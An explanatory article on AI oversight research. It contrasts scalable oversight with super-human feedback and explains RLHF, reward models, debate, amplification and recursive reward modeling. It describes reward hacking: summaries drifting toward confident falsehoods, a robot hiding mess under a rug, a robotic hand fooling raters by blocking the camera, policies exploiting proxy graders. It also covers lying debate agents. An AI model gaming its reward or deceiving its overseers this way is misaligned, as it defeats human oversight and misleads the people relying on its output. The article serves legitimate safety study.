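# How scalable oversight differs from super-human feedback

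## What problem do both terms address?

"Scalable oversight" and "super-human feedback" are AI safety terms that both concern the judgments people give when they train an AI system to do what they want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used "scalable oversight" for the problem of training a system well on an objective that is too expensive to evaluate on every example. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger later used "super-human feedback" for feedback that aims to convey a person's intentions to a system in training better than that person could alone and unaided. Krueger thought the two ideas were very similar and only tentatively suggested that they might differ. Whether they do depends on how people produce these judgments, how expensive the judgments are, and how they are used in training.

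### How a model learns from judgments

Some objectives can be written in a few lines of code, such as whether a chess program won its game. There is no such test for a good summary, though most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on preferences like these. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three processes: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the policy.

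The policy is the model in training. It takes an input, such as an article, and produces an output, such as a summary, by sampling from a probability distribution over all possible outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues started with a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They gathered several summaries of each post from that model and other sources, then showed them in pairs to hired raters, who picked the better one. Each recorded pick is a label. Raters compare outputs instead of scoring each one because people struggle to give consistent absolute scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

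Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy produces an output, the output receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-reward outputs become more probable. This takes many trials. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million trials and had about 60,000 human judgments for summarisation. People can't score every attempt, so the researchers train another model, the reward model, to predict human judgments and score outputs that nobody has looked at.

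In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the reward model gives each summary $y$ of a text $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$. The gap between two numbers yields a predicted chance that a rater will prefer summary A to summary B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made come out as probable as possible. The policy then trains on this score, less a penalty:

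$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from $\pi_0$. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on a fairly narrow range of outputs, and its scores for very different text may be useless.

RLHF is no longer the only way to train a language model after pretraining on raw text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one of several components. Another uses verifiable rewards. Where a program can check the answer, as it can for many mathematical problems, the reward doesn't require a rater. Summaries, advice and much other open-ended work have no such checker, so the reward still has to come from a judgment. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

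A proxy here is a signal that is easier to obtain than a thorough evaluation and is used in its place, though it tracks that evaluation imperfectly. RLHF usually relies on two proxies, one based on the other. The reward model stands in for the rater, whose quick choices stand in for the conclusions they would reach after checking properly.

### Two summaries of a long report

Suppose a model has written two summaries of a long report on flood defences, and a rater must choose between them. The rater has two minutes, which is enough to read both summaries but not the report. Summary A is crisp and confident, and says the report recommends a new dam. Summary B is clumsier, and says the report rejected a dam. The rater picks A, but would have picked B after spending two hours checking the summaries against the report.

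The two-minute pick is quick but could clearly be improved. A colleague who knew the report might have corrected it in a sentence, and a search tool might have done so by finding the passage about the dam. The two-hour check is the thorough evaluation, meaning the judgment a person reaches after as much time and checking as the task needs. It takes sixty times as long. A developer with 1,000 hours of rater time (the "oversight budget") can get 30,000 quick picks or 500 thorough evaluations.

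Those numbers are invented but plausible. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues timed their raters while training a model to summarise whole novels. For a short passage, a rater spent about two and a half minutes reading and another minute and a half on each comparison. Reading a full book took over twelve hours on average, and writing a summary of it took over an hour more. They estimated that the rater time needed for 100,000 labels and written examples on pieces of books would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 entire books. This is why they cut the books into pieces.

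### Scarce labels and mistaken labels

Feedback can be inadequate because there is too little of it or because it is wrong. If every comparison needs the two-hour check, the developer's budget covers only 500. Even if all 500 are sound, the reward model may predict badly on the many kinds of summary they don't cover. A developer who buys 30,000 quick picks instead has plenty of labels, but if raters tend to reward confident claims they can't check, the reward model learns to favor confidence.

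Amodei and colleagues made much the same distinction between the ways an AI system can cause accidents. In one case, the designer specifies the wrong objective, and a system that maximises it does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In the other, the designer knows the right objective, or at least can evaluate it by some method such as asking a person, but can't do so often enough, and the system extrapolates badly from a few samples. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. It could ask people whether they have lost something, but it can't ask about every object on the floor. They placed scalable oversight in this second category, where the difficulty is how often the objective can be evaluated. Mistaken labels fit better in the first, since a system that learns them perfectly learns the mistakes too.

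Human feedback is scarce even for Reddit posts, which take little time to read. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of rater hours. They also found that, between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the training data raised their reward models' accuracy by only about 1.1%.

In a short online post, *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, Krueger (2023) expects the total human labour available to fall short of what robust alignment requires. Krueger describes roughly the default view among safety researchers at the time as being that a few thousand samples seem good enough in practice, and that in the limit one could pay everybody to give feedback. The post doesn't estimate how much labour is available or how much is required, so it does little to settle the disagreement.

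Haste is a common cause of mistaken labels, but not the only one. Casper and colleagues point out that employers often pay raters by the example, which rewards cutting corners. But they also cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which raters had unlimited time to find errors in model-written summaries and still missed more than half of the critical ones. Sometimes raters can't see what matters. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object using feedback from raters who saw only flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked the same to the raters as reaching for it. A different camera angle might have helped, but more labels of the same kind would not have.

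The two failures are separate in principle, but each makes the other worse. Thorough evaluation is expensive, so developers pay for quick judgments, which are more often wrong. Casper and colleagues list this trade-off between cost and quality as a fundamental limit of RLHF, meaning that better RLHF techniques can ease it but not remove it.

### What training does with a wrong judgment

A single bad label does little damage; the problem arises when a model is optimised against many of them. Suppose thousands of raters have made two-minute choices between summaries of thousands of reports like the flood report. The reward model learns whatever distinguishes the winning summaries from the losing ones, such as crispness and a firm recommendation near the top. Faithfulness to the report distinguishes them only weakly, because the raters did not have the report. Reinforcement learning then makes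 the policy more likely to produce whatever scores well. After enough rounds, the policy may put a firm recommendation in every summary, even when the report recommends nothing. The reward rises throughout, even as the summaries become less true.

This is reward hacking, in which a system scores highly by satisfying the letter of its objective while defeating its purpose. It requires no intent to deceive, only an update rule that favours high scores and an easy way to get one. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose designer notices that it ordinarily uses more bleach when it gets the office cleaner. If the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

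Something like the summary example happened when Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the text and skipped irrelevant opening material. Raters preferred the results even to human-written reference summaries, though not to a baseline that just copied the first three sentences. The instructions had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers also suspected that some raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy, since a copied sentence is presumably faithful to the source, but they did not isolate this effect in an experiment. The labels were not measuring quite what the researchers wanted. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers agreed with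 one another about 60% of the time, but with the hired raters only 46% of the time.

The follow-up project tried to improve the labels themselves. Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular comments on their work. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of paired comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). There was no longer a clear sign that raters were judging something different from what the researchers intended. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because each choice was between two summaries and chance alone would produce 50% agreement.

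Over-optimisation still occurred with good labels. In the same project, the researchers trained a range of policies against an early reward model, varying the penalty $\beta$ to control how heavily each policy was optimised, and asked raters to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the raters' approval fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, until high scores went with summaries that people liked less. The problem here was that the reward model imitated the raters imperfectly, because it had only a limited set of comparisons to learn from. In the copying case, the suspected problem was a shortcut that the raters themselves took. More labels of the same kind can help with the first problem but not the second, because a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly will reproduce any shortcut they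 share.

Scalable oversight, in the 2016 sense, addresses cases like the two-hour check on the flood report, which gives the right judgment but takes too long to repeat for every summary. Krueger suggests that a method may count as super-human feedback even if it isn't scalable, and even on tasks where ordinary human feedback is easy to get, as long as it improves on that feedback. The colleague who tells the rater that the report rejected the dam would be a candidate, even if the correction took ten seconds and the colleague knew only that one report.

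## What did "scalable oversight" mean in Concrete Problems in AI Safety?

Section 5 of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, describes scalable oversight in detail, again using the example of the office-cleaning robot. Its designers would like it to maximise something like how happy the user would be with the office after looking at it closely for a few hours, which is much like the two-hour check on the flood report. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so in practice the robot must learn from signals that are quicker to obtain, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

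A person who spent hours in the office would mark the robot down for a broken vase or a heap of rubbish under the rug, but a proxy such as a check for visible dirt would miss both. Amodei and colleagues therefore expect the gap between the thorough evaluation and its proxies to make other problems worse, including harmful side effects and reward hacking. They suggest using the oversight budget more efficiently, for example by consulting the true objective occasionally and an imperfect proxy often.

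All of this assumes that the inspection gets the right answer. Amodei and colleagues describe a "reliable but sparse" measure of true approval, and none of the methods they propose in section 5 would correct a mistake in it. The obstacle they had in mind was the time and expense of inspection. The problem, which they call "scalable supervision" in the abstract, arises even if the robot is no better at cleaning than the user, though later writers used "scalable oversight" mainly for systems that outperform their supervisors.

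Speed can also be an obstacle. In their section on safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues consider having a robot check potentially unsafe actions with a person before taking them. The robot may need to try more actions than people have time to check, or to act faster than they can judge.

### Learning when most rewards are hidden

Amodei and colleagues offer semi-supervised reinforcement learning as one framework for the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent (the system in training) sees its reward throughout. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward on only a small fraction of episodes (complete attempts at the task) or of the steps within them, but its performance still counts on every episode. The robot might clean an office 10,000 times and receive the user's considered verdict on 100 of those attempts, though the aim is to clean well every time.

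In the random setting, the agent sees the reward for a random subset of episodes. In the active setting, it can request the reward for whichever episodes or steps would be most useful for learning, and the goal is to keep both the number of requests and the training time low. Amodei and colleagues found the active setting most interesting, but they also allowed for intermediate cases.

As a baseline, the agent could ignore every episode without a reward label and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. With one label per hundred episodes, the robot would clean the office a hundred times for each attempt it learned from. The challenge is to use the unlabelled episodes well enough to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had a label.

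One way is supervised reward learning, which uses a reward model to fill in the missing rewards, as RLHF does. It also makes some allowance for predicted rewards being less certain than known ones. Semi-supervised or active reward learning tries to train the reward model with fewer labels. For example, the agent might learn to recognise salient events, such as moving something off a desk, and request the reward for those.

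Unlabelled episodes are also useful without any guess at their rewards. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards. In value iteration, the algorithm repeatedly updates its estimates using the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that this leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ gives less weight to later rewards. An unlabelled episode gives no information about $r$, but it shows which states follow which, which improves the estimate of $P$. Amodei and colleagues call this unsupervised value iteration. If the robot has learned from a few inspections that users like an empty bin, it can learn from unlabelled episodes which actions lead to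 one. Unsupervised model learning applies the same idea to agents that plan with an explicit model of their environment, since every episode is another example of how the environment behaves. Neither technique helps if the robot is wrong about what users like.

In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues say that this discussion draws heavily on an informal essay by one of them, Paul Christiano. Christiano discusses the same problem in *Efficient feedback*, on Arbital, using the example of a question-answering system. People could write a database of good answers once and train many systems on it. But a system that imitates those answers learns to respond as people do, even where it could do better or where its best option would be to admit ignorance. Scoring the system's own answers avoids this, but those answers change as it learns, so people have to keep scoring. Christiano suggests training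 an evaluator to predict the scores, asking people about the most informative cases, and combining their feedback with other labelled and unlabelled data. He worried that the effort of providing feedback might be a long-term obstacle to AI control methods that need a lot of human involvement. In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) still listed semi-supervised learning among the problems to solve, this time for a scheme in which an expert trains a weak agent and then works with it to find better decisions.

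An important part of semi-supervised reinforcement learning is finding proxies for the true reward and learning when to trust them. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot whose true reward is a detailed human evaluation. It could learn that asking "is the room clean?" gives a useful approximation, and later that checking for visible dirt is even easier and often good enough. They also argue that the robot would avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because it benefits when the user's reaction is informative about the true reward, and hiding the mess would break that link.

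This argument depends on the thorough evaluations catching the hidden messes. If the robot hides a mess in 1% of episodes and the user inspects 100 episodes at random, there is about a 37% chance that none of them contains a hidden mess. The robot would then have no evidence that the user's reaction was misleading. Active requests might do better, but only if something about the episodes with hidden messes makes them look worth inspecting.

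### What 100 thorough evaluations can buy

This example, which is not from the paper, shows how much a proxy can add to a small number of thorough evaluations. Suppose the designer wants to know the average true reward of the robot's current policy, and thoroughly inspecting one episode takes two hours. Inspecting 10,000 episodes would take 20,000 hours, while inspecting 100 would take 200.

Using the 100 inspections alone, the designer can just average them. If the true reward has a variance of 1, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.10$. But a camera can also score visible dirt in all 100 of those episodes and in 10,000 others at almost no cost. Write $T$ for the true reward and $P$ for the camera's score. A better estimate is the average camera score over the 10,000 other episodes, plus a correction for how far the camera was off in the 100 inspected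 ones:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{j=1}^{10{,}000} P_j \;+\; \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} (T_i - P_i)$$

A camera that scores every office 0.5 too high does no harm here, because the correction subtracts 0.5 on average. What matters is how much the gap between $T$ and $P$ varies from one episode to the next. If both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance of the gap is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$. The standard error is then

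$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{100} + \frac{1}{10{,}000}} = \sqrt{0.0021} \approx 0.046$$

That is less than half the original error for the same 200 hours. The designer would need about 476 inspections, or about 950 hours, to do as well with inspections alone.

The saving depends on a good proxy. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the gap is 1, so the camera doesn't help. The saving also depends on drawing the inspected episodes at random from the same population as the others, and training makes this difficult.

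Suppose the designer trains the robot to maximise the camera's score plus the correction. The correction adds the same number to every episode, so it doesn't change which behaviour scores best. The robot therefore just maximises the camera's score, and it discovers the rug. In the new episodes, the average camera score rises by 2 while the true reward falls by 1. The designer's formula, with its correction from the old episodes, gives a rise of 2, which is 3 too high. The standard error of 0.046 doesn't include this error, because it measures only sampling variation among episodes of the old kind.

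Another 100 inspections would reveal the problem, but they would take another 200 hours and might give a less precise estimate than before. If hiding messes has reduced the correlation to 0.3, the same formula gives a standard error of about 0.119, which is larger than the error from ignoring the camera. A formula that gave the camera less weight could avoid that, but would still improve little on using inspections alone. A reward model can make finer corrections than a single number can, since it can learn that a clean floor is weaker evidence of a clean office when the rug has a bump in it. But it can learn this only from inspections of offices with bumps in the rug, and there may have been none before training began.

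### Hints and delegation

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning still relies on evaluations of particular episodes or steps. Amodei and colleagues also consider distant supervision, in which people supply facts about the system's decisions in aggregate, or noisy hints about the correct evaluations. Their examples come from work on classifying text and extracting information from it. In one method, a user gives statistics for a whole population, for example that sentences contain at least one noun on average. In a system called DeepDive, users supply rules that each generate many weak labels. Another method starts with labelling rules that catch only a few of the relevant cases and extrapolates more general patterns from them.

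The office manager might tell the cleaning robot that staff want back about one in fifty of the things they leave on the floor. Giving this estimate takes a few seconds, and it applies to every episode. It would be enough to show that a robot that threw everything away was making mistakes, but not to identify which items it should keep. Amodei and colleagues note that agents pose a further difficulty, because their actions affect what they see next, whereas much of statistical learning assumes that examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

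Hierarchical reinforcement learning, which they thought particularly promising, divides the work between agents. A top-level agent takes a few abstract actions and receives rewards for them, both over long periods. For an action such as "clean the kitchen", it delegates to a sub-agent and rewards it for completing the job. The sub-agent may delegate in turn, until agents at the lowest level move the mop. People have to evaluate only the top-level agent, which can learn from few rewards because it doesn't need to master the details. The sub-agents get plenty of rewards from the agents above them. In another footnote, Amodei and colleagues point out that a sub-agent might fail to serve the top-level agent's real goals, much as the top-level agent might fail to serve a person's.

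Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a version of this can work. They assume that raters can give reliable feedback only on outputs below some length. In their example, a long argumentative essay, a high-level policy chooses which argument to make next and low-level policies write the passages. If the essay has $H_h$ arguments and each passage takes $H_l$ steps to write, the whole essay takes $H_h \times H_l$ steps, but a rater never has to judge anything longer than the larger of $H_h$ and $H_l$ steps. With ten arguments of 200 words each (invented numbers), a rater would read 200 words at a time instead of 2,000.

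A passage might score well by itself and still leave the essay in a bad position for the next argument. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus at the end of each passage that achieves the goal the high-level policy set for it. The bonus is at least twice the highest reward the entire essay could earn, so eloquence can't make up for missing the goal.

When raters give numerical scores, feedback on the passages is then enough to train both levels. Yan and Lipton measure success by regret, the total shortfall from the best possible hierarchical policy over training. They show that the regrets from the separate passage-writing tasks add rather than multiply. With a standard learning algorithm, total regret after $K$ episodes grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. When raters only say which of two outputs they prefer, feedback on passages may not be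 enough, and raters may also have to compare high-level choices, taking into account how well the low-level policies currently write.

These guarantees depend on someone supplying good goals that the low-level policies can always reach. Yan and Lipton argue that people often know how to set such goals, since they already write essays from outlines and divide books into chapters. But regret is measured against the best hierarchical policy that uses the same goals, so if the outlines are poor, the system can have almost no regret and still write poor essays.

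### From Atari to expert feedback

Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with small experiments. Researchers could take a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and provide the reward on a random 10% of episodes to see whether the agent still learns nearly as quickly as it does when every episode is rewarded. Amodei and colleagues thought this was quite likely to succeed because the rewards in such tasks are so simple.

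Atari video games would come next, with the score on the screen as a natural proxy for the true reward. An agent that sees its true reward only a few times should discover that the displayed score predicts it, and then learn to play by watching the display. Researchers could make this harder by letting the agent change the display without changing the real score, or by making it pause the game to see the score. They could also remove the display and let the agent request the reward for particular moments, such as when an enemy ship blows up. If agents could learn from few enough rewards, people could provide them directly, perhaps for robot locomotion.

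Christiano, Leike and colleagues did much of this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which shares two authors with *Concrete Problems*. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving the agents the true reward. A reward model learned from paired comparisons, as in the summary projects, but here the comparisons were between clips one to two seconds long. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, or about 0.1% according to the conference abstract.

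On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents learned substantially on most of them and outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on one, the driving game Enduro. Random exploration seldom gets a car past its rivals in Enduro, and raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, agents trained on human feedback never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. The researchers also used 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function to compare with.

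They also tested what happens when all the comparisons come from the beginning of training, using simulated raters that preferred whichever clip earned more true reward. The agents performed poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The simulated raters had made no mistakes, but the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the comparisons stopped before the agent began to exploit what the reward model had missed. This is the same problem as in the example of the robot and the rug. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

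Choosing which clips to ask people about worked less well than Amodei and colleagues might have hoped. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this made performance worse than asking about random clips. They called their method a crude approximation and suggested choosing questions by the expected value of the answer, citing a 2016 workshop paper by Krueger, Leike and others on agents that are penalised for observing their rewards. Krueger had therefore worked on reducing the need for feedback years before proposing "super-human feedback".

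The project greatly reduced the number of judgments needed, but the judgments were easy. A person can tell in a few seconds whether a simulated robot is falling over. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 labels cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, and saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further. If each label required a two-hour inspection, the labels would cost far more than the computing. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up, also notes that each comparison carries little information, and that people see only a narrow range of behaviour to comment on if an agent explores badly.

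Judgments have become more expensive as models have taken on expert work. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem*, suggests that developers may eventually do best with far fewer, much more expensive labels than they use now. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to train on such labels. They introduce scalable oversight in its later sense, as the supervision of models that may surpass people, but then turn to the problem that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described in 2016, where experts can still judge the outputs but can't keep up with the number of them.

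In Ye and Benton's experiments, a stronger language model played the expert. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 graded them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for alignment research projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans. The expert gave each output a score and a written assessment. A copy of the weaker model served as the proxy and graded outputs during training. Ye and Benton trained the policy against the proxy for a while, used fresh assessments from the expert to improve the proxy, and then resumed training.

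To see how much improvement was possible, they also trained directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 assessments. This raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the research plans. They then measured how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unimproved proxy | 8% | 39% |
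| Expert feedback added to the proxy's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning, which changes the proxy's internal parameters, clearly worked best. Adding feedback to the prompt helped with the stories but was no better than the unimproved proxy for the research plans. The written feedback mattered a great deal. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy for the story task on the expert's scores alone, the policy began to exploit it within 200 training steps of every update. A proxy trained on written feedback alone did as well as one trained on the same amount of data with both written feedback and scores.

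Ye and Benton tried showing the expert the outputs on which the proxy's grades varied most, and those on which proxy and expert disagreed most, but again neither produced a better proxy than random selection. They tested this only with the method that adds feedback to the prompt. They also found that agreement between proxy and expert fell as training went on, and fell faster for proxies that were easier to exploit. Checking for this also used up expert assessments, and with the prompting method, most of the expert budget went on detecting over-optimisation and choosing between candidate proxies.

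The study covers two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and Ye and Benton acknowledge that a language model is a simplified stand-in for a human expert. They also measured success by the expert's scores, so if Claude Opus 4.1 judges short stories poorly, a method that fully recovers the gain has reproduced those poor judgments at a third of the cost.

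## What counts as super-human feedback?

In an online post on 6 February 2019, Krueger wrote that he had started calling debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling "super-human feedback" techniques. He wanted a name for methods that try to improve people's judgments, rather than use those judgments more efficiently. In each of the three, a person judges with help from AI systems.

Krueger counts a method as super-human feedback if it aims to outperform "a single, unaided human H" at giving feedback about H's intentions for training an AI system. He liked the term because it made clear what the three methods had in common and might lead people to think of others. He suggested one himself, a team of humans. The rest of the post tentatively compares super-human feedback with scalable oversight. He gives no worked example and no test of whether a method succeeds, so deciding what counts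 depends largely on how one reads the definition.

### The wording of the definition

Krueger wrote "aims to outperform", so a technique can count as super-human feedback even if it fails. For example, a debate that leaves its judge more confused than before still counts, because its designers meant it to help. The name can therefore mislead, since a method called super-human feedback may not give better feedback than a person would.

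The baseline is one person working alone. "Unaided" rules out AI assistants, colleagues and special tools, so the flood-report rater who uses a search tool to find the passage about the dam is already past the baseline. The time allowed is less clear, because Krueger doesn't say how long H has, and a rater can work alone and unaided for two minutes or two hours.

The standard for feedback is how well it reflects what H wants. The rater in the flood example wants an accurate summary but picks the inaccurate one by mistake, so a colleague who points out the mistake helps the rater express what they wanted. If another colleague thinks summaries should be more technical and persuades the rater to vote that way, the label becomes a worse guide to the rater's intentions, though the colleague may well be right about summaries.

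Finally, the feedback has to be for training. A checker that blocks a released model's false summaries is useful, but it doesn't change the model unless someone trains the model on its verdicts. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a scheme in which a person with AI help both supplies answers for a model to imitate and inspects the model from time to time as it changes. The answers are feedback in Krueger's sense, while the inspections are closer to monitoring.

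### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue in front of a human judge. Both agents see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win.

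For the flood report, the question would be a request to summarise it, and the two agents would answer with summaries A and B. The second agent objects that A is wrong about the dam and shows the rater the sentence on page 212 that rejects the dam. The first agent might reply that page 212 concerns an old proposal and that the report later recommends a different dam. The second agent says that no later page does so, and the first has no page to show. The rater picks B after reading a few sentences. Irving and colleagues allow agents to reveal small parts of a text that is too long for the judge to read, though this works only if the agents can't fake the excerpts. After training, an agent can give its summary without a debate.

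The person still makes the final judgment, but now hears the best objection each side can find. Recognising an error is easier than finding one. Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A person deciding alone might have thought of neither point. The agents follow one line of argument until it reaches something the judge can settle, rather than listing every consideration, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. An agent that switches to Hawaii loses because it failed to defend its first answer.

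All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question. In their own experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two agents, one honest and one lying, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. When the liar had to commit in advance to one wrong digit, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time, but the judge's task was easier because it only had to choose between two digits instead of ten. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest agent won 74.4% of the time, which is the fairer comparison with 59.4%. That is still a clear improvement, but the judge had no intentions and the question had a known answer. Irving and colleagues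 also played an informal version with people, who argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found it extremely difficult to lie. They left proper tests to later work.

They also worried about the judge. People tend to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a rater who is sure that every flood report recommends a dam may dismiss page 212. A long debate may be hard to follow even when each step is easy to check. And if one agent is much stronger than the other, it may get away with lies its opponent can't expose. Using copies of the same model for both sides should help with this imbalance.

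### Amplification

In amplification, the person gets assistants instead of advocates. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human expert H answers a question with the help of several copies of X, the agent in training. H breaks the question into smaller ones, copies of X answer those, and H puts together a final answer. X then learns to give that final answer directly.

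Suppose H has to say which summary of the flood report is better. H asks one copy of X whether the report recommends a dam, another what it does recommend, and a third whether summary B leaves any of this out. H learns that the report rejected the dam and picks B. If the report is too long for X to answer one of these questions in one go, the same procedure can split the question by chapter and then by page, so H never has to read the whole report. Christiano and colleagues give a similar example, assessing the risks in a hundred-page design document.

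At the beginning X is useless, because it answers at random. H can answer some questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then handle slightly harder questions by passing the easy parts to X, and X learns from those answers too. One of the test tasks shows how this builds up. X had to say where an item ends up after $k$ repetitions of the same shuffle $\sigma$, and H could split the problem in half:

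$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}\big(\sigma^{k}(x)\big)$$

Once X can work out four repetitions, H can get eight by asking X twice. X learns to do eight in one step, and then H can get sixteen. No one needs to know the answer for sixteen in advance.

X learned this and four similar tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations from the "expert" of how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But the expert was a hand-written program that automatically received correct answers to its simplest questions. As Christiano and colleagues say, the results provide no evidence on whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

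H's intentions affect the result through the way H combines the answers. The copies of X can describe summary B as accurate but clumsy, and H decides that accuracy matters more. In practice H doesn't do this for every question. A second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and generates the data X trains on. The labels still come from H's judgment, but usually indirectly, as they do when a reward model replaces a human rater.

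The combined system should outperform H alone if the assistants' answers are useful. Christiano and colleagues need only a small improvement. If ten copies of X directed by H do just 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from them. But an assistant that misreads the report and says it recommends the dam will make H more confident in the wrong summary. Small errors also add up. If a decision depends on five answers, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 77%.

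Irving and colleagues, who arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification, point to another difference between the two. In amplification, a person, or a model imitating one, has to think of the right questions. A debater is rewarded for finding flaws in the opponent's argument, so debate might expose a flaw that no person would have thought to ask about. They add that amplification could gain the same advantage by training the questioner to expose the answerer's mistakes.

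### Recursive reward modeling

During an internship at DeepMind, Krueger helped write the original paper on the third method, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Leike, Krueger and colleagues start from training with a reward model, as in RLHF. They point out that "unaided humans" can't use this for tasks whose results they can't evaluate. Krueger also used the word "unaided" in his definition a few months later. They propose training a series of agents. The user trains the first, $A_1$, on a simple job. $A_1$ then helps the user evaluate the work of $A_2$, which has a harder job, and $A_2$ helps with $A_3$.

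For the flood report, $A_1$ might learn to find the passage that bears on a given claim. A rater can tell within two minutes whether it has found the right one. $A_2$ learns to write summaries. When $A_2$ produces summaries A and B, $A_1$ puts the passage that rejects the dam next to A's sentence recommending it, and the rater picks B. That choice helps train the reward model, which then scores thousands of other summaries by $A_2$.

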